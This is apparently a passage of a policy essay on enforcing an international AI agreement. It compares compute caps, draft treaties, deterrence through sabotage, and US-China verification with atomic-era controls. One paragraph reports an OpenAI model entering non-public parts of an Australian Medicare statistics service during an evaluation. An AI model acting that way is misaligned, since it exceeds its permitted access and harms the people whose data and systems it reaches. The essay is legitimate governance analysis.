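Several differences between atomic energy and AI affect enforcement. In 1946 one government owned all the bombs and all the large plants. Private companies now lead AI development, which Klyman and Piliero (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024) describe as spread over tens of firms and countries. A violation could therefore begin without any government's knowledge. Unlike atomic energy in 1946, AI is already widely used by businesses and consumers, so closing data centres as a penalty would hurt many people who had broken no rule. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. Anyone who obtains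 a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can copy them and run the model elsewhere.

No event has demonstrated the danger of advanced AI the way Hiroshima demonstrated the danger of the atomic bomb. Every government in the UNAEC accepted that atomic bombs were extraordinarily destructive, but governments today disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. A government that doubts the danger is likely to see enforcement as an attack on its economy.

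Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, thinks an international structure like the one for nuclear technology may suit AI that could cause serious, widespread harm, requires large resources to acquire, and depends on physical assets that others can monitor. This is why most proposals for an agreement focus on compute, the specialised chips and data centres used to train and run AI systems.

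### What would count as a violation

An early proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), is a draft treaty that would ban AI systems developed using more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) use the same limit in a much fuller draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval. Any cluster with more computing power than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The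 draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Anyone who exceeded the limits without permission would be presumed to be building superintelligence. The Board of Consultants had wanted a similar rule for reactors, so that inspectors would not have to prove what an owner intended.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would combine limits built into chips with a global chip registry, export controls and production quotas. It would prevent training above a compute ceiling, and the paper mentions 10²⁵ FLOP as a figure that regulatory proposals often use.

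In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) describe a system that needs no treaty, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). If a state makes an aggressive bid to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project, and the expectation of sabotage is supposed to discourage the attempt. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the clearest trigger for sabotage as "intelligence recursion", or fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems design their successors.

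| | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Hendrycks and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as a violation | Training above 10²⁴ FLOP, undeclared chip clusters, banned research | Training above a compute ceiling | A bid for dominance, especially through fully autonomous AI research |
| Who decides | The United States and China together; any party may also act on its own judgement | Regulators who license, track and audit chips | Each rival government |
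| Who can block a response | Either the United States or China can block a joint response, but not another party's own action | Nobody needs to vote on limits that work automatically | Nobody |
| What follows | Closer monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions, sabotage or military strikes | The hardware stops the run; regulators fine data centres or seize chips | Sabotage that can escalate from covert interference to military strikes |

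A FLOP limit is easier to apply than a general judgement about danger, but it goes out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP at the start. The ban on research is meant to slow this trend, but they expect some progress to continue.

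Whoever can change the limit therefore has a large influence on what counts as a violation. In the MIRI draft, the head of the agreement's technical agency could lower the limit at once if delay would be dangerous, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the United States and China both approved it. Either country could weaken the agreement over time by refusing to approve changes. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest a standing panel of experts and regulators that could act quickly. The panel would use broad tests of ability to detect when models achieved the same results with less computation.

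Most nuclear proliferation crises were also disputes about where the line between peaceful and dangerous uses lay, as the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich points out in RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory for the regulation of artificial intelligence?* But Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* that even one old bomb transforms a country's position, whereas the strategic value of AI rises gradually. A training run 10 per cent over the limit would be a clear violation but would add little danger, and few governments would risk a war over it. Baruch's list had a similar weakness, since it put an unlicensed plant in the same class as an illegal bomb.

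### Enforcement through the Security Council

Miotti proposes that governments report anyone suspected of building highly dangerous AI to the UN Security Council, and leaves the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. The Council now has fifteen members and needs nine votes for a substantive decision, but each of its five permanent members can still veto one. The People's Republic of China has held China's seat since 1971, so the two leading countries in AI, the United States and China, can each block sanctions or military action, even against themselves.

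If an American company exceeded the limit with its government's support, Miotti's draft would require the United States to report the company to a Council where it could veto any response. China could protect a Chinese company in the same way, and either country could protect an ally. The Council would be useful mainly against a state that no permanent member wanted to defend.

*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the International Atomic Energy Agency can report nuclear violations, but only the Security Council can order sanctions. After an opposition group revealed a secret Iranian nuclear programme in 2002, the agency reported Iran to the Council, which imposed several rounds of sanctions. It could do so only because none of the five permanent members used its veto. In 2015 Iran accepted limits and extensive inspections in return for relief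 from sanctions. The United States left that agreement in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, although inspectors had found Iran to be complying, and Iran then began to reduce its compliance. The Council could put pressure on Iran, but no one could make the United States, a permanent member, keep to the agreement.

An AI treaty could copy Baruch's remedy by having its members promise not to veto punishment. This would probably be harder to negotiate now than in 1946. The United States could count on a majority then, but neither it nor China could be as confident of finding nine votes in the Security Council today, so both would have Gromyko's reason to refuse, which was the risk of being outvoted.

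### A council of two

Scher and colleagues would give the main decisions to an Executive Council with only two initial members, the United States and China. Neither could outvote the other, which would remove the fear of a hostile majority that Gromyko expressed in 1947. But each could veto much more than punishment. Either could overrule the technical agency or block a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site.

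Suppose China suspects that the United States is hiding a data centre. It notifies the American government, which has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If China is not satisfied, it can ask the Executive Council for an inspection, and the United States must open the site within 24 hours of the Council's decision. But the United States must vote for that decision and approve the inspectors. If it refuses, China gets neither an inspection nor a formal finding that the United States broke the agreement.

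On this point the accused state might have more protection than the Soviet Union asked for in 1947, when it offered to let inspectors make some decisions by majority vote. The MIRI draft partly makes up for this. American and Chinese intelligence services would keep watching, the technical agency would have to give both governments all its information, and whistleblowers could claim asylum abroad. An American refusal would also make China more suspicious.

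The timetable would be too slow for some violations. At half their maximum speed, 10,000 H100 chips could complete 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over two days, before the explanation was due. A run a hundred times larger would take the same chips nearly eight months. Scher and colleagues set the limit below the level they expected to be dangerous with 2025 methods, so inspectors might still have time to stop the larger run. That margin would shrink as training became more efficient.

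The START treaties on American and Russian nuclear weapons offer some evidence about joint bodies that decide by consensus. According to Wasil and colleagues, the two countries settled their disputes under the first treaty through diplomacy and a joint commission. The commission under its successor, New START, last met in October 2021. Russia halted inspections in August 2022 and suspended its participation in February 2023, citing Western support for Ukraine. Both countries said they would keep to the limits on weapons, but neither could confirm the other's compliance by inspection any longer. A consensus body cannot force a great power to keep to a treaty, though it can clear up misunderstandings between governments that want the treaty to last.

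### Action by the parties themselves

For this reason, Scher and colleagues do not make enforcement depend on the Executive Council. If a party had "credible evidence" that someone was trying to build superintelligence, it could take "Protective Actions", which include cyberattacks, seizure of chips and military strikes. It would normally try sanctions and an appeal to the UN Security Council first, but could skip these steps in an emergency. It would have to publish its reasons and stop once the danger had passed. The other parties would promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council would review the action afterwards.

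This removes the veto over enforcement but leaves one over the later review. Suppose the United States bombs a Chinese data centre because of faulty intelligence. The Executive Council, which has the United States as one of its two members, then considers whether the strike was necessary. The draft requires consensus for all "proactive" decisions, so the United States can block a finding against itself if such a finding counts as proactive. A veto in 1946 would have protected a great power that broke the rules, but this one would also protect a great power that attacked a country complying with them.

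The draft uses self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter as the basis for the right to act. Like the wider meaning of "armed attack" that Baruch's delegation suggested, it would leave each government to judge whether the threat was real. It goes further than the delegation's suggestion by also covering countries outside the agreement, which would not have accepted this wider idea of self-defence.

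Military power would also limit what the parties could do to each other. Scher and colleagues cite precedents including the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iranian centrifuges, the American bombing of Iraq in 1998, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran in June 2025. None of the targets had nuclear weapons. A strike on the United States or China could lead to nuclear war, and fear of that might restrain an attacker as much as any voting rule. Acheson and Lippmann argued in 1946 that the veto was irrelevant for much the same reason.

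Enforcement by the parties would make more difference when the violator was a smaller state with a powerful protector. If a Chinese ally built an illegal data centre, the United States could disable it without China's vote, and China would already have promised not to retaliate. China might break that promise, but it would have to risk a confrontation rather than just vote no. Baruch's plan would have removed a Soviet ally's protection in the same way.

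Britain, France and Russia, the other permanent members of the Security Council, would start without a seat on the Executive Council. Scher and colleagues allow for more members and recognise that powerful states will join only if the agreement suits their interests. But under a consensus rule each new member would add a veto, so making the Executive Council more representative would make inspections harder to approve.

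### Approval before training

A veto protects a violator when other governments need approval to act against it, but it restrains a developer that needs approval to begin. Under the MIRI draft, a training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could start only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both agreed in writing. A refusal by either would prevent the run without anyone having to organise a punishment.

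Al Ramiah and colleagues compare this kind of control with income tax. An employer withholds tax before paying wages, and the tax office can later pursue anyone who has paid too little. In their scheme, limits built into the chips and licences to use them would work like withholding, while fines and seizures would work like the later collection. The hardware might automatically shut down a large cluster that passed the limit.

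A government that wants to keep an AI agreement can enforce it against companies by fining a data centre or confiscating its chips. But no authority could collect a fine from the United States or China against its will, so automatic limits would be more valuable than fines if a government supported a violation.

But these limits work only on chips that have them, and a country with its own chip factories could try to make chips without them. Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that some of the hardware is not ready for use, and Scher and colleagues think owners could probably bypass current remote monitoring. Inspectors would still have to find undeclared clusters, and governments would again have to decide how to respond.

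Scher and colleagues mention stronger devices that they leave out of their draft. New chips could need regular approval from several countries to keep working, or the United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters. Either device would discourage countries from leaving the agreement. It would also let a government damage its rival's economy during an unrelated dispute, and neither country is likely to accept that risk while its businesses depend on the same chips. A licence needed only for large new training runs would be less useful for blackmail, because existing services could continue without it.

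### Deterrence by sabotage

MAIM has no council or formal vote. Hendrycks and Khoja reason that a state with sole control of superintelligence could develop weapons that defeat even its rivals' nuclear forces. The rivals could not trust a promise to use it peacefully, so they would try to stop the project. They probably could, because the largest data centres are hard to hide or bury, most laboratories have weak security, and the best chips depend on fragile supply chains. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a review by the think tank IAPS, describes possible attacks on data centres and their energy supply. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) says threats of sabotage could become the default if governments agree on nothing else, but would be stable only if each side can see what the other is doing and sabotage it.

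One objection to deterrence through mutual sabotage of AI is that states would not know exactly what to avoid. Wildeford's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where the line is clearly a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that fully autonomous AI research is a usable line and that deterrence can tolerate some ambiguity. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without defining "sufficiently", and no rival has taken down the American power grid. But a power grid failure is public, whereas a laboratory can automate its research one task at a time, and outsiders may not notice when the last human researcher stops making decisions. The laboratory's own government may not know how much automation a rival will tolerate.

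Even a clear line might come too late. David Abecassis, who also worked on the MIRI draft, argues that automated research could produce superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that most projections give months or years, and that governments could set an earlier line if they knew more about each other's projects. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* states the underlying assumption that outsiders can detect some stage of progress and interrupt it in time. Baruch and the Board of Consultants relied on a similar assumption about seized plants, but they could estimate the warning time from the known steps in making a bomb. Nobody has yet watched an AI system develop into superintelligence, so estimates of the warning time for AI are much less certain.

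Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND raise a different problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that stops its project loses the project, and a state that suffers sabotage also loses the project, so it might as well try. A simple calculation shows when this is right. Let stopping be worth 0 and let success be worth W, with probability q. If sabotage succeeds instead, the state pays a further cost c beyond the lost project. Trying is worthwhile if

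qW > (1 − q)c.

If c is zero, the state will try whenever it has any chance of success. If W is 10 and c is 2, it will try when its chance of success is above about 17 per cent. To deter a state with a 30 per cent chance, c would have to exceed 4.3. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show that destroying the project is not enough to deter a state unless sabotage is almost certain to work.

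Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a determined state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow its research, reveal its intentions and give rivals grounds for stronger measures. These drawbacks are real, but the state pays for protection whether or not sabotage succeeds, and protection makes the project more likely to succeed. The threat of stronger measures is a stronger deterrent because it increases what the state stands to lose.

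Stronger measures bring the risk of war. Rehman and colleagues fear attacks on projects that are less advanced than rivals believe, and Jason Ross Arnold, another critic, fears sudden, unforeseen advances. Hendrycks and Khoja say that any race for superintelligence carries these dangers, and that agreed steps of escalation would reduce them. They are right that a frightened government might attack even without a theory of deterrence. But once a government has publicly threatened sabotage, it may feel obliged to act on doubtful evidence to remain credible.

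*Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI could help developers detect spies and resist cyberattacks. If quieter methods stopped working, rivals could threaten only missile strikes, which would make the situation dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to avoid defences that others might see as a drastic escalation. Yet Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang also want to keep powerful models away from terrorists and other rogue actors, which requires good security for the models' weights. A laboratory could protect its weights and leave its power supply exposed, but many defences against thieves would also keep out foreign saboteurs.

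MAIM can begin without a treaty, but Hendrycks and Khoja expect its more stable forms to include shared verification and enforcement. Governments would then have to either decide together whether an inspection had revealed a violation or let each country act on its own reading of the evidence. The United States and China would be unlikely to join a joint body that could approve an attack on their data centres without their consent.

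## The order of concessions and inspections in an AI agreement

Rules about punishment would matter only once the United States and China had accepted limits on AI. By early December 2026 they had agreed to discuss the risks of AI and to warn each other of serious incidents. Neither had publicly promised to limit the systems it builds, declare its data centres or admit inspectors.

### The talks of September and November 2026

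Xi Jinping, the Chinese president, paid a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. On the last night, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents in its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The Chinese government confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, quotes the two governments' texts, which are nearly identical and both give the purpose of the dialogue as "to exchange views on risks and benefits". The White House also said the leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, but the Chinese text kept the usual name.

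Neither government defined "incident". Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that American officials had earlier proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security. The White House left that criterion out of its fact sheet. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what notice each side would give the other.

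A case from June 2026 shows why the definition matters. An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service during an internal training and evaluation exercise, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The American government could reasonably have treated this as a matter for OpenAI and Australia, but the Chinese government could just as reasonably have wanted to know what the model might do to Chinese systems.

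On 10 November, American Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). China's public summary had not listed these subjects. A week later, EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff the channel or what a government should do after receiving an alert. By then, the two governments had still not announced a separate date for the November exchange.

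Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control", according to the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews's *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

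The next day Bessent gave a more specific result on television, saying the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account of the meeting does not mention military decisions. Bessent first said the commitment covered "any military decisions", then said it covered "major" operations. Under the second version, an AI system could start a minor attack by itself. Neither version specifies whether a person must approve each target or only the start of an operation, and neither government has explained how the understanding would work, as Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

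Even a strict version of this promise would restrict only how armed forces use AI, so both countries could still train any system they liked. The dialogue also has a weaker mandate than the UNAEC, which had to propose controls. The American and Chinese delegates only have to exchange views.

The American government wants to keep it that way. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance", a remark Stan quotes. Trump said that month that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Xi has spoken more warmly of cooperation, but his government has not published any limits it would accept.

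### What each side would have to give up

Unlike the two sides in 1946, the United States and China both have the technology in question, but the United States is ahead and has better access to chips. The most advanced American chip that China can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent called second-tier. He said China had ordered few of them while it tried to develop its own chips, and was probably many years behind. The United States tightened its restrictions again around the time of the Shenzhen meeting, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

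An agreement would require the United States to disclose what its companies have built but not released. Without this information, China could not tell whether a limit on training would stop the race or only hold back everyone else after an American company had won. But the disclosure would also help China, because a developer that knows an ability is achievable can invest in it with more confidence. China would probably also ask for better chips. Withholding chips is the main way the United States can slow Chinese development, so American officials would want to concede them late.

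China would have to reveal how much computing power it has and where it is. A full declaration might include military data centres and chips that Chinese companies had acquired despite American export controls. If the agreement limited training, China would also have to give up its chance to catch up, at least for a time.

| Step | What the United States would give up | What China would give up | Could it be undone? |
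|---|---|---|---|
| Incident alerts | Secrecy about accidents, including those involving unreleased models | The same | No |
| Declarations of chips and data centres | Secrecy about government sites; many commercial ones are already public | Secrecy about its total computing power | No |
| Inspections | Some commercial and military secrets | The same | A country can stop visits but cannot take back what inspectors know |
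| A limit on training | The full use of its advantage in chips | Its chance to catch up by training larger models | Yes, by resuming training |
| Looser chip controls | A way to slow Chinese development | Nothing directly | The United States can stop new sales but cannot recover chips it has delivered |
| Publication of research | Its companies' lead in methods | Less, as long as it is behind | No |

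Each side's willingness to go first depends on how much it values the lead. Bessent warned in September that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). In the threshold formula for the atomic stages, this belief gives being let down an extremely low value. If that value is −50, full agreement is worth 10 and stopping is worth 4, the United States would have to be 90 per cent sure that China would keep its side before taking a step that could lose it the race. A Chinese government with the same fear would need to be as sure of the United States.

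### If the process stopped halfway

If an AI agreement followed Baruch's order, China would declare its data centres and admit inspectors first, both countries would then limit training, and the United States would loosen its chip controls last. If the agreement collapsed after the inspections, China would have lost more. The United States would have a map of Chinese computing power and would still control its own chip exports. China would have a map of American data centres, but it could have found many of the commercial ones from company announcements and satellite images.

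In the opposite order, the United States would sell advanced chips first and China would open its data centres afterwards. If China then refused inspection, the United States could stop further sales, but the chips already in China would remain useful for years. American officials would object to this order for the same reason Baruch's team objected to destroying the bombs before controls existed.

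A limit on training would favor the United States at first, though it looks more even because both countries would stop at once. American companies could keep using their stronger models, and China could not train equivalents. The long-term effect would depend on whether the agreement also stopped the building of chip factories. Stopping it would preserve the American hardware advantage, but if China could keep building factories during a five-year pause, it might eliminate much of that advantage. Negotiators could easily agree to a "pause" and then find that each government meant something different by it.

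The nearest equivalent to the American stock of bombs is a set of trained models. A model's weights are a file, and nobody can prove that every copy has been deleted. An American promise to delete a powerful model would therefore be harder to check than a promise to dismantle a bomb, because a bomb contains fissile material that inspectors can weigh.

But model weights are useless without chips to run them. A country could have used a hidden bomb at full strength, but with a hidden model and a few dozen chips it could run only a few copies. To do research or fight a cyberwar on a large scale, it would need a large data centre. The chips are thus the more valuable stockpile, just as the American plants were worth more than the nine bombs of 1946. The 1947 dispute over what "destruction" meant could also return, because a country that deleted its weights but kept its chips, code and training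 data could make the model again.

China's unreleased models and undeclared computing power resemble the secret research and uranium that Wallace called the Soviet Union's "two cards". But American companies have unreleased models too, and China knows as little about them as the United States does about China's. Both sides therefore have something to disclose and could do so at the same time, which was harder to arrange in 1946.

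### What inspectors could establish

Counting new chips is probably the easiest part of verification. Only a few factories can make the most advanced ones, and inspectors with access to production records could register each chip before it left the factory. Chips already in use are harder to count because owners have resold and rented them, and smugglers have moved some across borders. These older chips would matter less as they wore out or fell behind newer ones. The United States would still need access to Chinese chip factories, because otherwise China could produce chips outside the register.

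Large data centres are hard to hide. An Nvidia H100 chip, with its share of servers and cooling, uses roughly 1.4 kilowatts. A hundred thousand of them need about 140 megawatts, which is more than 100,000 average American homes use. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines. But a thousand chips need only about 1.4 megawatts and would fit in an ordinary industrial building. At half their maximum speed, they could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the training limit in the MIRI draft, in about 23 days.

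Sixteen H100s, the most that the MIRI draft would allow outside monitored sites, would need about four years for the same run, so the limit is sensible at first. But if the computation needed for a given ability kept falling by a factor of three each year, after four years sixteen chips could produce an equally able model in about 18 days. Inspectors would have to look for ever smaller clusters, which satellites and electricity records are least likely to reveal. The draft's ban on research is meant to stop the required computation from falling, but research is much harder to inspect than chips.

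Inspectors who locate the chips still have to determine what they are being used for. In conventional training, thousands of chips constantly exchange large amounts of data, while a finished model can answer users' questions on a few chips at a time. A device on the network cables could therefore help distinguish training from ordinary use. Newer training methods make the difference less clear. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from the results. Much of the computation goes into producing the attempts, and the network traffic can resemble that of a model serving customers.

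For a training run that a developer has declared, inspectors could check the calculation itself:

1. The developer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy. The fingerprint does not reveal the contents, but it would not match a copy that the developer had altered later.
2. The inspectors choose some intervals at random after the run.
3. A computer that both sides trust repeats the training for those intervals, starting from the saved copies and the declared data.
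4. If the results match, allowing for small rounding differences, the developer did the calculation it declared.

This takes little work. If a developer had falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, a random check of 60 would find at least one false interval about 95 per cent of the time, since the chance of missing them all is 0.95⁶⁰, or roughly 0.05. In a run with 10,000 intervals, the inspectors would repeat only 0.6 per cent of the computation.

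A successful check would not rule out a second, undeclared run on other chips, so the method depends on a reliable count of chips, much as checks on declared atomic plants depended on a search for hidden ones. Establishing what the finished model could do would take separate tests. Researchers have demonstrated parts of the method on a small scale, but hostile governments have never relied on it to police each other's largest data centres.

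### Commercial and military secrets

Inspectors who walked through an atomic plant would have learned about it, and that disclosure could not have been undone. AI inspectors might need to learn less, because the trusted computer could report only whether the results matched, without revealing the weights or the training data. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, suggests that cooperation could begin with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information.

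But someone has to build the trusted computer. The inspected country would fear that the computer secretly copied the weights, and the inspecting country would fear that its hosts had tampered with it. The two countries could design it together and examine randomly chosen parts, which would take time and a willingness to share expertise. American companies would have more to lose from a leak because their methods are more advanced. In 1946 the country that was behind worried most about what inspectors would see, but in AI the leader also has strong reasons to worry.

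Even with sealed computers, inspectors would have to know where the data centres were and at least roughly how much power they used, and a government planning sabotage would want the same information. This is the trade-off between reassurance and exposure that Coe and Vaynman described, and it would be worst for hidden military sites. Commercial data centres are already exposed, so their owners would lose little by declaring them.

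The two governments would probably want to exempt military data centres from inspection. That would leave a large gap, because the same kinds of chips can train commercial or military systems, and a government could move a forbidden training run to an exempt building. A narrower exemption would let the military keep its data and models secret but require it to register its chips and accept limits on the connections between them. Inspectors could then be fairly sure that a site was too small or too poorly connected for a large training run, even if they didn't know what work it did. Both governments would still have to reveal how many chips their armed forces had.

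### Plan A

A detailed proposal from July 2026 would make the leader give up much more early on than Baruch's plan did. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean and colleagues, 2026), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, describes a scenario called Plan A. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race to superintelligence. The agreement makes all AI research public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders and then improve their systems slowly. Humanity delays superintelligence until 2040.

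Plan A recommends a course of action but does not expect governments to follow it. It is written as a scenario because many policy proposals look sensible until someone tries to describe, year by year, how they would succeed. It forecasts that AI companies will probably build systems smarter than humans within one to ten years, so a deal in 2029 might come too late. In the scenario, the deal arrives "only in the nick of time".

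Publishing AI research would answer the Soviet complaint that the American plan preserved a monopoly. Chinese companies could use American discoveries, and the leader would no longer have a private advantage from its methods. Companies in several countries would continue to build AI, so the industry would not have to be owned and run by an international Authority of the kind Oppenheimer's group proposed for atomic energy. Public research would also help governments judge for themselves whether others were keeping to the agreement, whereas in 1946 the Soviet Union would have had to rely on a commission in which it was usually outvoted.

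Plan A would not remove the problem of going first. The United States would give up its lead in research near the beginning, and it could not take back what it had published if China later cheated. Larsen and colleagues answer that the lead is worth much less than American officials suppose. They do not expect the winner of a race to be far ahead or to keep control of its superintelligent systems. An official who believed this would see little to lose in publishing. Bessent's view that nothing else would matter if China won favors keeping the research secret. Plan A is therefore more likely to appeal to a government that already fears the technology itself.

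Publishing AI research would make covert projects easier to notice but also easier to carry out. Plan A discusses such projects in a separate supplement. If most research is public, a laboratory that suddenly stops publishing attracts attention. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans were probably working on a bomb. But public research would also give a covert project the best available methods, so it would need only hidden chips and enough engineers. Each published improvement in efficiency would reduce the number of chips it needed. Complete openness about research therefore makes it more important to count computing power accurately.

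Plan A also includes "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side would be able to destroy the other's computing power. If the agreement broke down, this threat would not depend on a vote or on continued inspections, and it could discourage a government from using the collapse to race ahead. The fallback has the advantage of being symmetrical, whereas under the American plan of 1946 the United States alone would have had atomic weapons if the transition had failed early.

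The threat works only if each side's chips stay within the other's reach. Under Plan A, both governments would have to permanently accept the kind of exposure that Soviet officials had reason to fear in 1946. Each would also have to refrain from moving its chips underground or dispersing them, although both would be ordinary military precautions.

### Reasons to think AI is easier to stage

Negotiators could not easily have divided American disarmament into small steps when the world had only nine bombs. Computing power is much easier to divide. Two governments could each place 5 per cent of their chips under monitoring every month, and either could stop if the other missed a month. They would need little trust to begin, because neither would risk much in any one step. The United States and China could also inspect each other from the first day, since both have AI companies and data centres.

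They would still have to agree on what counts as an equal step. Suppose, for illustration, that the United States had four million advanced chips and China one million. Placing 5 per cent under monitoring would then mean 200,000 American chips and 50,000 Chinese ones. China would call this fair because the larger country contributed more, but the ratio of unmonitored chips would remain four to one. Submitting equal numbers would be worse for China, because its whole stock would be under monitoring while the United States still had three million unmonitored chips.

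Some steps in an AI agreement are also easier to reverse. A company that stops a training run can save its work and continue later, so it would lose less from a short trial pause than from dismantling a factory. Existing services could keep running during the pause. Governments might accept several short pauses, each with a fixed end, before considering a permanent limit.

### Reasons to think it is harder

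The most valuable things in AI, such as training methods and model weights, are also the easiest to copy. Once a country has published a method or lost control of a model's weights, no later stage of an agreement can restore its position. A country that learned how to make an atomic bomb still had to build enormous plants, while a country that obtains a finished model needs only the chips to run it.

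AI would also keep improving between the steps. A bomb dismantled in 1946 would still have been about as large a concession in 1948, so negotiators could at least count what each side had given up. A fixed limit on computation would restrict AI less as training became more efficient, so the parties would have to renegotiate that step every year or two, and each renegotiation could fail.

The most serious difference between atomic weapons and AI may be the value of a lead. Once a country had enough atomic bombs to retaliate after an attack, more bombs added little to its safety, which helped make the American and Soviet limits of 1972 possible. Nobody knows whether AI has a similar point. If AI systems can speed up the research that produces better AI systems, a lead could grow by itself.

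For example, one country might be six months ahead of its rival while both progress at the same rate. If AI then doubles the speed of the leading country's research, that country will make two years of progress in the next year while its rival makes one. Its lead, measured at the rival's pace, will grow from six months to eighteen. A few months of undetected cheating could then decide the outcome, so a government would need far better inspection than if leads stayed constant or shrank.

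A lead may not grow this way, because rivals can copy published work, steal secrets or hire away researchers, and faster research may run short of chips. Larsen and colleagues do not expect the winner of a race to be far ahead, but they fear that a tiny group could control the world's only superintelligent systems for some months, long enough to take over the world. Even a lead that grew only briefly and lasted less than a year could make its owner reluctant to give it up.
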